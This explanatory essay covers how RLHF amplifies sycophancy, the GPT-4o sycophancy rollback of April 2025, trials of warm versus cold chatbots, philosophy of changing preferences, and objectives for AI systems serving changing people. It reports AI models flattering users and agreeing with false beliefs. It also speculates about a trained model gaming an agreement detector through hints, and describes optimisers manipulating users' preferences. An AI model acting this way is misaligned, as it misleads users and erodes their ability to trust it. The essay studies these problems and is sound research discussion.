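Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or good judgement calls for a different response. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for agreement with a user's false belief, and works out when RLHF makes such agreement more common. As in the example of the tired raters, training that reaches its optimum multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by exp(β × its advantage in reward). β is the inverse of the penalty strength λ and measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards.

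Training increases the share of answers that the reward model scores higher. Suppose a user thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and the starting model agrees in 20 answers out of 100. If agreeing answers all score one point more than correcting ones and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, which raises the share of agreeing answers to 40 per cent. If they score one point less, the share falls to 8 per cent.

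When rewards vary within each group, training increases agreement exactly when

average of exp(β × reward) over agreeing answers > average of exp(β × reward) over correcting answers

With a small β, this amounts to comparing the average rewards, but with a larger β, a few exceptional answers can decide the result. Suppose every correcting answer scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, a particularly charming one, scores 5. Agreeing answers then average 0.5. Light training, with a β of 0.1, reduces their share from 20 to 19 per cent, while heavier training, with a β of 1, raises it from 20 to 59 per cent. The results of light training therefore wouldn't reveal the effect of heavier training.

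The reward model learns its bias toward agreement from comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward when their average log-odds of being preferred are above zero. Raters may prefer agreement because it feels kinder or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with a thumbs-up button.

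The researchers tested existing reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, generating more candidates increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers scored higher and reduced it on the others.

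The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is

(1/β) × ln(average of exp(β × reward) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for correcting answers)

or zero if this number is negative. In the example with the charming answer and a β of 1, it is about 1.76, which brings agreement back to 20 per cent. The starting model's own sycophancy stays. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that avoid an increase, this one stays closest to ordinary RLHF. They did not train a model with it, and it depends on software that can reliably detect agreement. A model under training could learn to exploit that software's errors, for example by agreeing through hints.

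### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Its training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

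Before its release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the evaluations that OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. Like hindsight training, this would help where an answer's faults come to light later. It would help less if months of agreeable answers had changed what satisfied people.

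OpenAI has the records and its explanation fits the theory, but it called the explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the new signal. The episode is good evidence that users' approval can mislead a company about a model. It lasted only a few days and does not show a lasting change in anyone's preferences.

### A month with a warm or cold chatbot

The most detailed evidence on lasting changes comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025). They ran two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults between April and June 2025. In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had one session and answered another survey about a month later.

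The researchers varied how strongly the chatbot sought a relationship with the user. A warm version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the friendship, while a cold one was formal and distant. They controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal calculations of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. They scaled the vector by a multiplier λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, and at 0 the model behaved as usual. Unlike a written instruction, the vector kept working when a user asked the chatbot to act differently.

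Participants were randomly assigned a dose, a topic (personal matters or British politics), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. In separate tests, the vector also made the model much more sycophantic, so some of the effects of warmth may be due to the model agreeing with people more.

After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100. In the first session, they found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The warm versions lost 0.17 points per session, which fits hedonic adaptation, but the cold versions gained 0.19. More than half of the change therefore came from participants finding the cold versions more engaging over time. They rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout.

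Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings overestimate how much people will like a warm chatbot in the long run. The warm versions were still ahead after a month, but by less than the early ratings suggested. A company that waited four weeks to ask users would still have chosen a warm version for engagement, though with less confidence.

Engagement, attachment and interest in future AI companionship all peaked at moderate warmth, a λ of about 0.5, and were lower at 1, where the chatbot may have seemed overfamiliar. The researchers also scored 100 language models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior, and newer models scored higher. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, more than halfway from neutral to the most appealing level. The scores do not show whether training on human approval caused the rise.

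### Did people want it more as they liked it less?

Each Friday, participants rated how sad they felt that their conversations had finished for the week. Kirk and colleagues use this separation distress as a measure of wanting. Separation distress averaged 6 points higher with warm versions of the chatbot. It rose in all groups over the month, more steeply at higher values of λ, while people felt less and less that the chatbot understood them.

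The rise came mainly in the final week, when the conversations were about to end for good. People may have been reacting to the ending rather than to a desire that had built up over weeks. The single-session trial helps a little to separate these explanations, because its participants faced an ending too. Participants in both trials could finish by saying goodbye to the chatbot, which took extra time for no extra pay. In the main trial 44 per cent did, twice the odds after a single session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials. Warm versions also did not get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones when averaged over all doses.

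Participants also rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, those with warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than those with cold ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. Talking about personal matters instead of politics added 7.5 points. When participants had only one session, neither difference was statistically significant a month later. These ratings are better evidence of a changed preference than the sadness ratings, because they concern what participants expected to do after the study. However, participants gave them on the last day, and nobody checked whether the intention lasted or whether they acted on it. The trial also required participants to come back every weekday, so their attendance does not show how much they wanted to.

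The table compares warm with cold versions. Differences are in points out of 100 except in the last two rows, which use standard deviations.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging, first session | 11 |
| Engaging, twentieth session | 4 |
| Helpful, average over the month | 0.2 |
| Sadness when conversations end | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | 5.8 |
| Emotional health after the month | 0.00 |
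| Social health after the month | 0.04 |

A company that trained its chatbot on how engaging people found it, or on how much they wanted to return to such chatbots, would make it warmer. Neither difference in the last two rows is statistically significant, so they give no reason to make it warmer. The estimates are precise enough to rule out a large benefit of warmth over coldness. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, but this advantage shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics.

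Kirk and colleagues classified participants by whether their liking and their separation distress rose or fell. For 23 per cent, liking fell while distress rose, which they call a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. The estimate rises to one for every 11 when people who discuss personal matters with a warm version are compared with people who discuss politics with a cold one. These figures are less alarming than the word "dependency" suggests, because the classification counts any rise or fall, however small, and the final week affected the distress scores. Liking and distress rose together in the largest group, which made up 45 per cent of participants.

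### Whom people turn to afterwards

Other trials support the finding that talking to an AI makes people want to do so again, though some of the change looks like learning. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, report a trial with OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose AI for discussing personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.)

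The researchers had randomly assigned the topics of conversation, and the shift depended on them:

| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Any topic | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

Using ChatGPT for other purposes had no such effect, so familiarity with the product can't explain the change. People whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were also more likely to choose AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, and people who share more feelings also give a chatbot more to validate.

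In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70 per cent of those who talked to an AI and 46 per cent of those who talked to a human said they would choose an AI next time, compared with about 68 and 62 per cent beforehand. Most of the gap therefore came from people who had talked to a human and became more willing to do so again. People who talked to an AI, including those who had wanted a human, also came to think more highly of its emotional support. As with the crosswords, they may have discovered a liking they already had, and a system that serves people well would also produce that kind of change.

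Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of AI sycophancy, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or used none. Compared with the neutral group, people with the sycophantic AI were more inclined to take their problems to it, relative to friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people.

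Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI leads people to expect more from their human relationships. As in the example of the designer and her income, the AI would raise a person's aspiration level while their friends stay the same. The data fit this account, because the fall in satisfaction was related to how close the AI came to making people feel as understood as humans did. But the researchers did not measure people's standards directly, and the effect is small.

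People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI as the weeks went by, and to a lesser extent by the neutral one. This contradicts Kirk and colleagues' British trial, in which the feeling declined. The two trials used different models, schedules and questions, so the reason for the difference is unclear. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic AI. Letting users choose a chatbot's personality would therefore not remove sycophancy.

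### Contrary results on loneliness and habit

The British trial found no effect of warmth on well-being, but a French one found harm from the conversations themselves. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked some participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the sample as 12,365 people and reports that participants enjoyed the conversations. The two results are compatible. In the British trial, Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones and had no randomly assigned group without a chatbot, so they could have missed a harm that both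 kinds caused equally.

Other studies disagree about whether chatbots relieve loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) found that companion apps do. In a two-week trial with 296 new students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), a supportive chatbot did no more for loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal, while texting with another student reduced it. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in which lonely people turned to chatbots and may have become lonelier as a result. If so, the chatbot would add to the demand it serves, as in the stock model of habits. But that study observed people's own choices, so something else in their lives could have caused both the chatbot use and the increased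 loneliness.

Some people describe their chatbot use as an addiction. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments in which users reported relapses and conflict with the rest of their lives. The researchers searched for such accounts, so the number doesn't show how common the problem is.

The clearest contrary evidence on habit comes from a trial that checked whether people kept using a chatbot after researchers stopped asking them to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes how researchers assigned people to three weeks of either Replika, a popular companion app, or word games, then checked four weeks later who was still using them. The word games were more habit-forming, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026),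 which reports 183 participants. The trial was small, and an average can hide a few people who become strongly attached. But it measured whether people went back, while the larger trials asked them what they felt or intended.

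## Which of a changing person's preferences should count

In several of the chatbot trials, people who had talked to an AI about personal matters became more willing to do so again. A company could cite their new preference as evidence that it had served them well, while a critic could point to the old one and argue that the company had changed them for its own benefit. More data would not settle this disagreement, because they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about which preferences count.

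### Parfit's addiction case

*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) examines the idea that a life goes better the more it fulfils a person's desires. Parfit imagines injecting the reader with an addictive drug that makes them wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injection and its after-effects are neither pleasant nor painful, but going without for more than an hour would be very painful. Parfit provides a lifelong supply, so the reader never has to go without, and the rest of each day is the same as before.

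Under what Parfit calls a summative theory, each fulfilled desire adds to the value of a life and each unfulfilled desire subtracts from it, in proportion to its strength. If the morning desire has a strength of 10 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2, the drug improves the reader's life by 8 points a day, or nearly 3,000 a year. Parfit finds this implausible because the reader gains only the fulfilment of a desire that the drug created.

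One possible repair is to ignore any desire that the person would rather not have. Parfit rejects this because it implies that agony isn't bad for the person in it. Someone in agony intensely wants not to be in that state but would much rather not have this desire, so the desire wouldn't count.

Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about all of one's life or a part of it considered as a whole. The reader would prefer not to become addicted and, once addicted, would prefer to stop. The morning desires no longer count separately, because the reader already considered them in forming the global preference. The people who gave up money to keep time limits on their phones expressed a similar preference.

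### Objections to Parfit's answer

Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that the addiction case is possible. The reader intensely wants the injection and still wants it while it happens, so it is hard to see how they could get no pleasure from it. Parfit's own account of pleasure implies that they would enjoy it, since he counts an experience as pleasant if the person wants it while having it. A pleasant, harmless injection whose supply never runs out is much like a morning coffee. Heathwood suspects that the word "addiction" distorts people's judgement of the case because it normally implies distress or harm.

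The experiments on wanting and liking partly answer this objection, because they suggest that strong wanting can occur without pleasure. But Heathwood believes that desire and pleasure go together in only one sense of "desire", and the wanting in these experiments may be desire in a different sense.

Heathwood also asks why a weak global preference should outweigh strong daily ones. He compares the reader to someone whose severe religious upbringing has left them with an aversion to innocent pleasures. Losing the aversion would be best, but if that is impossible, he thinks the person should enjoy the pleasures and put up with the discomfort. The term "global" is unclear too, because a young man's hope of becoming a philosopher isn't about his whole life, yet it seems to be the kind of desire Parfit wants to count.

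Parfit's second argument against adding up desires compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life of small daily pleasures. The small pleasures eventually add up to more, but Parfit would still choose the fifty years. Heathwood replies with a series of lives in which each seems better than the one before. A hundred years that are each 95 per cent as good seem better than the fifty, two hundred slightly less good years seem better again, and enough such steps lead to the long, dull life. Someone who accepts every step can deny that the long, dull life is better than the fifty years only by denying that "better than" carries over from one step to the next. The dispute matters for any system that adds up small satisfactions, such as those from a feed of mildly pleasant videos.

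Parfit may be right about the addiction case, but his answer works there because the reader objects to the addiction both before and after it begins. It does not clearly settle cases in which a change also alters the person's global preferences.

### A life that someone would come to love

Heathwood describes such a change. A billionaire offers Ruth, an orchestral violinist, a different life. She would move to a city she dislikes, work as a hotel manager and make friends with people she now has no wish to meet. She could never return. A drug would gradually make her want all of this and stop her longing for her old life. Her present life is good, with some disappointments. The ratings below are invented.

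| | Present life | New life |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 7 | 2 |
| Ruth after the change | 3 | 9 |

If Ruth's present preferences count, she should refuse. The best argument for counting them is that they belong to the person who has to decide. Counting them also protects her, because otherwise anyone could justify changing her by making sure she approved afterwards. The main difficulty is that people often do well to try things they don't yet want. Heathwood's example is a diner who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it. The diner may already want a delicious meal and only be wrong about where to find one, so the example is a weaker objection than it seems. Ruth isn't making that kind of mistake, because nothing in the new life would satisfy her as she is now.

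If her later preferences count instead, they can reflect what she learns from living the life she chose. But they would support whichever decision she makes, because she will prefer the new life by 9 to 3 if she goes and the old one by 7 to 2 if she stays. Parfit noticed the same problem in a choice between going to a party and staying home to read *King Lear*. If he would be glad of either choice, being glad afterward doesn't show that he chose the better one.

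He proposed judging each alternative by the preferences he would have in it, so the better evening is the one he would be *more* glad of. By this standard, Ruth's new life is better for her, by 9 to 7. The comparison assumes that a point means the same before and after the drug, which was also a problem with adding up Bob's rewards in his two states. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him in a case like Ruth's, yet says he would turn it down. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, because he doubts that reason requires people always to choose what is best for themselves. On his view, an AI system could make Ruth's life go as well as possible only by putting her through a change that she could reasonably refuse.

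### What Ruth can't know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. Becoming a parent is a common example. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul argues that such experiences often teach people something they could not have learned otherwise. If taking the drug is like this, Ruth cannot fill in the bottom row of the table before she decides. She can ask people who took the drug, but they already have the new preferences, and a 9 on their scale may not equal a 9 on hers. Paul suggests that a person in this position can ask whether they want to discover who they would become.

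This is also a problem for preference learning, because asking Ruth more questions today would not reveal how she would feel about the new life. A system could use similar people's ratings to predict her later ones, but it would still need a rule for how much her later ratings should count now.

### Averaging over one's selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew proposes that when deciding whether to adopt a child or emigrate, he should treat himself as a group of selves with different values and choose the option those selves value most on a weighted average. *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]* applies this rule to AI systems whose own goals could change.

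Let w be the weight that Ruth gives to her present self, with the rest going to her future self. If she stays, both selves rate her life at 7, so the average is 7. If she goes, the average is

2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Going scores above 7 only if w is below 2/7, or about 0.29. With equal weights, going scores 5.5, so she should stay. The rule's main advantage is that neither self gets a veto. Ruth can accept some changes she now dislikes, but only if her later enthusiasm outweighs her present objection.

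Choosing the weights is difficult. If every year of Ruth's life counts equally and she has forty left, her present self might get a weight of 1/40. Going would then score about 8.8, so almost any lasting change that she ended up liking would pass. Giving her present self most of the weight would bring back the problem of the unadventurous diner. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) raises this difficulty and adds that dividing a life into separate moments ignores what makes it the life of one person. According to Carroll and colleagues, Parfit thought that people can evaluate a life only from some particular time within it. Whoever sets the weights for Ruth will also have their own preferences.

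Pettigrew has also used his averages to judge nudges, designs that steer people's choices without forbidding any option. A common test is whether people approve of the nudge by their own standards. Pettigrew takes up an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein that a nudge towards a transformative experience may pass this test only because it changed the person's standards. An average that includes the person's earlier values is harder to manipulate in this way, if those values keep enough weight.

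### Informed and reflective preferences

Another answer is to count what Ruth would want if she knew all the facts and had time to think without pressure. This deals well with mistaken beliefs. A student who avoids chemistry because she wrongly believes she has no talent for it would want something else if she knew better, and a good adviser would take that into account.

Information can remove only the disagreements that come from ignorance. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, distinguish a fundamental change in what a person wants from a new want that comes from learning about the world. Ruth's change is fundamental. She could know every detail of the hotel and still rate the life there at 2, while her later self, equally well informed, would rate it at 9. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes the same point about informed preferences that change through drift, deliberate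 effort or transformation.

The ideal itself also has a problem. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that the usual requirements, such as full information and no pressure, are themselves preferences about how to form preferences. It calls these meta-preferences, a term that also covers wishes about one's own desires, such as the wish to be free of racist instincts. Meta-preferences could settle many conflicts among the preferences a person has at one time. But Ruth's meta-preferences may change along with her other preferences. She now believes people should shape their tastes by practice, but after taking the drug she might see nothing wrong with using a pill instead.

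A person might reflect carefully and still want something strange. Parfit discusses the philosopher John Rawls's example of a man who could do important work in mathematics but, knowing all the facts, prefers to count blades of grass. Some philosophers conclude that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. A list of such things would give Ruth a fixed standard for comparing the two lives, but somebody would have to decide what belongs on it, and it would be worrying if an AI company did.

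### Choosing an outlook

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, model people who choose their own outlook. A person has several possible worldviews, each of which gives its own value to every action, and can hold a mixture of them. The person judges a possible change partly by their current worldview and partly by the one they would adopt. In the model, someone with worldview α values moving to worldview α′ at

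(1 − λ) U(α′, z) + λ U(α, z)

Here z is the action they would take with the new worldview, and U is how much a worldview values that action. The weight on the current worldview is λ, which is between 0 and 1. A person with a low λ has what the researchers call a flexible mindset, and can more easily judge a possible life as they would see it once living it.

For Ruth, the formula gives 9 − 7λ for the new life and 7 for the present one, the same as Pettigrew's average. But Pettigrew's weights are part of a theory of how people should choose, while λ is a psychological trait that helps to explain how they do choose. Ruth or an AI system therefore can't infer the right weight from the size of λ, because an optimistic person might readily adopt an outlook that serves them badly.

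The proofs by Bernheim and colleagues show a risk of gradual change. With the ratings in the table, Ruth keeps her present worldview if λ is above 2/7. But suppose the new outlook would make her more content with everything, so that she would rate her present life at 8 instead of 3 and the new one still at 9. The model then predicts that she will end up with the new outlook and the new life, however small a weight above zero she gives to views she doesn't yet hold.

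If λ is high, she gets there in steps. She first adopts part of the new outlook and carries on as a violinist, because the same life now feels better. From this mixed outlook, another small step looks attractive, and she gives her eventual departure little weight because it is far off. She would have refused the whole change if the billionaire had insisted on an immediate answer. Real people can't choose their outlook this freely, but the model shows how a series of changes, each acceptable when it happens, can lead someone to a life they would have rejected at the start.

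### Wanting only what one can get

Someone might give Ruth new desires, but people may also give up desires that they have no chance of fulfilling. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter from a book first published in 1983, Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If only the fox's wants matter, keeping the grapes from it does no harm, since it no longer wants them. But it stopped wanting them because it couldn't have them. Elster calls preferences formed this way adaptive, and asks why they should guide decisions about what people get.

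The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised a similar concern about poverty and the oppression of women. People who have had very little for a long time may learn to expect little and say they are content. Sen and Nussbaum therefore look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. An AI system that considered only satisfaction could succeed by shrinking people's options until they stopped wanting anything else.

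Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* replies that many of these preferences are rational and worth pursuing. Suppose a hand injury ends Ruth's performing career, and over several years she comes to love teaching. Her new preference is adaptive, since she formed it because she could no longer perform, but it would be cruel to discount it. It would also be cruel to discount the preferences of people born with a mobility disability who have built their idea of a good life around it.

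The injury and the drug both leave Ruth loving a life she would once have rejected. If it seems right to respect her love of teaching and wrong to give her the drug, the reason must involve how each change came about.

### What makes a change legitimate

In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Legitimacy depends on the process of change rather than the new values, because the change also alters the standard by which those values would be judged. Ammann suggests looking at how much the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

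Suppose Ruth is curious about hotel work and tries it for a month one summer. She enjoys it more than she expected, goes back the next year and eventually leaves the orchestra. On Ammann's account, this change would be largely legitimate because she could have stopped at any point. The change caused by the billionaire's drug would be much less legitimate, even if Ruth agreed to take it, because she couldn't reverse it. A recommender that fills her evenings with videos about hotels falls somewhere in between. She can close the app, but she didn't set out to change and may not notice that she is changing.

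Preventing a legitimate change can also do harm. If Ruth's AI assistant recommended only concerts and music courses because her records were full of them, she might never discover the hotel. Ammann warns of "value collapse", in which an explicit measure narrows people's attention to whatever it captures. A school that judges pupils by their grades may stop noticing their curiosity, and is then less likely to discover that grades were an incomplete measure. Ammann's argument rests partly on freedom, since most people would object to a society that kept them from pursuits that might change them, and partly on the fact that people have often been wrong about what matters and need room to find out.

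However, the ability to turn back can't be a strict requirement. Parents cannot undo having a child, and most people don't regard parental love as illegitimate. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and allows for degrees of legitimacy. The account explains well how the summer job differs from the drug, but it leaves open how much control is enough.

The choice of training method also depends on why a person's answers differ over time. Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system could weight older and newer answers differently when people's moral views have legitimately changed, and use noise-resistant methods when their answers vary at random. Choosing between these methods requires knowing which has happened, and people's choices alone don't reveal it.

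### Five conditions on a path of preferences

In Kanwal and Tran's framework, Constructive Alignment, the system tries to improve a person's well-being but may use only policies that meet certain conditions on how the person changes. They present five conditions, and the last column of the table shows how each applies to Ruth and the drug.

| Condition | What it requires | Does the drug meet it? |
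|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limited conflict between wants, goals, identity and values | Probably, once her longings have gone |
| Reflective endorsement | Little dissatisfaction when the person looks back at the end | Yes |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to a baseline and move away slowly | Only if the limits are generous |
| Epistemic integrity | No expected increase in factual errors that shape preferences | Yes, if the billionaire is honest |
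| Empowerment under uncertainty | More open options when the person's wishes are unclear | No, because she can't return |

The first two conditions cannot stop the drug, because it works by making Ruth content. Reflective endorsement uses her final preference state, so it has the same weakness as any appeal to later preferences. The protection has to come from the third and fifth conditions. Kanwal and Tran give a formula for the third, which measures the distance between the person's expected preference state under the system's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀:

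Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

This distance must never exceed a maximum δ_max, and its total over all steps must not exceed a budget B. Suppose the distance is the change in Ruth's rating of the new life, and the drug raises the rating from 2 to 9 at one point a month. The distance is 1 in the first month and 7 from the seventh month on. A δ_max of 7 would allow the drug, while a δ_max of 1 would stop it in the second month. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on speed, but the formula limits the total change so far at each step. Over ten years, the distances add up to 819, with only 28 of that from the first seven months. A lasting change adds to the total every month, so even a small one eventually exceeds any fixed B.

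The formula can also miss a large influence, because it compares averages. If a news app were equally likely to push Ruth strongly to the left or strongly to the right, her expected position could be the same as under the baseline. A measure that compared the whole range of likely outcomes would detect this influence.

Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measure, the limits and the baseline open, and say that other sets of conditions are possible. They also argue that the requirements should be stricter for systems with more influence. Developers who use the framework still have to make value judgements, but they must state them openly.

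### Education, therapy and advertising

Schools deliberately change what children want. Hayek's defence of learned wants relied on the fact that schools teach children to enjoy literature. Young pupils don't choose the lessons or the direction of the change, and they cannot leave, so a strict reading of Ammann's account would make much of ordinary schooling suspect. Schooling looks less suspect if the test is whether it increases pupils' ability to direct later changes themselves, as learning to read plainly does.

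The result for bounded influence depends on the baseline. An AI tutor that gives a boy a love of poetry has changed him a lot compared with no teaching, but perhaps hardly at all compared with a good human teacher. Kanwal and Tran suggest the human tutor as the baseline in education. This is sensible, though it would allow an AI tutor to copy a human tutor's prejudices. In earlier research, they found that students' preferences about education can rest on inaccurate beliefs and change when someone corrects those beliefs. The condition on factual errors allows that kind of influence.

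Therapy is easier for Ammann's account and harder for bounded influence. A smoker who asks for help wants a large change in their own desires and can stop attending. Successful therapy moves those desires far from where they would be without treatment, so a tight limit on influence would forbid it. The no-treatment baseline isn't neutral either, because in the habit model past smoking keeps up the demand for more. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough in cases such as addiction, where the existing path may itself be harmful. Compulsory treatment is harder to judge, because the patient may be grateful afterwards, but so would Ruth. A further test from medical ethics, which doesn't rely on later gratitude, is whether the patient had the capacity to decide freely at the time.

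Advertising can be harmless when it gives people accurate information that they can use or ignore. Repeated exposure is more troubling, because it can make people like a product more without informing them about it. An advertiser could rely on this effect without lying, leaving its customers dissatisfied or exceeding a generous limit on influence. Ammann's account handles this case better, because people can't do much to direct a change they don't notice.

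Both accounts are hardest to apply when many companies each have a small effect. If fifty advertisers each move Ruth's tastes by a tenth of a point in the same direction, her tastes move five points, even though each advertiser may have stayed within its limit. Galbraith's complaint that production creates the wants it serves was about this combined effect, which a limit on each system would not prevent.

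## Objectives for an AI system that serves a changing person

Developers who train an AI system have to decide whether Ruth's present or later preferences should count, although philosophers can leave the question open. A training algorithm needs an objective, a formula that scores every possible course of events. If the formula uses Ruth's ratings, it has to specify which ones.

### Eight objectives

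Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI system that serves a person whose reward function changes. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the formula in the table below. In the formulas, R_θ(t) is the reward that a person in preference state θ gives to step t, and Σ sums over all steps. The person's preference state is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

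| Objective | Formula | Reason for using it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t) | The person living through a moment should judge it | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Σ R_θ_H(t) | People often judge best in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Σ R_θ₀(t) | A system that ignores later preferences should have no reason to change them | It can lock people in, or change them anyway and leave them unhappy |
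| Natural shifts reward | Σ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ under inaction) × R_θ(t) | People should be free to develop as they would have without the system | It ignores improvements that depend on the system, and can still cause harmful changes |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ R_θₜ(t), but only for policies that leave preferences to develop as under inaction | A ban on influence makes real-time reward safe | It often permits nothing but inaction |
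| Myopic reward | R_θₜ(t), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | It permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ R_θ*(t) for one chosen state θ* | One preference state may be the right judge | Somebody has to choose it, and the system may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No sum; a policy has to pass two tests, explained below | No preference state should lose by the system's existence | It often permits nothing but inaction |

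Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Standard RLHF is close to final reward, because people compare answers after reading them. A company that fits a reward model once and then uses it to train a chatbot for long conversations comes close to initial reward. The match is loose, since a real reward model mixes the judgements of many people in many states.

The next table shows what the best policy does in four of the paper's examples. Three are familiar: Bob and the conspiracy theories, the trusting reader and the clickbait, and the tired woman whose fitness app could nudge her to exercise. The fourth is Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one. The table leaves out privileged reward because its result depends on which state is chosen.

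| Objective | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist | Pushes Derek into poetry | Sends the reader clickbait | Nudges the tired woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Yes | No | Only at the last step | Yes |
| Final | Yes | Yes, until the last step | No | Yes |
| Initial | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Natural shifts | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Constrained real-time | No | No | No | No |
| Myopic | No | Yes | Yes, whenever she is trusting | No |
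| ParetoUD | No | No | No | No |

Only constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the first three outcomes, by always choosing inaction. For the news reader, inaction means ordinary news. The columns for Bob and the tired woman are identical because the two cases have the same numbers.

### Lock-in

Initial reward is the objective closest to measuring a person's wants and then serving them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns a man's preferences while he still endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot then encourages those patterns, because he would have rated this highly when it learned his preferences. Without the chatbot, he might have come to question them.

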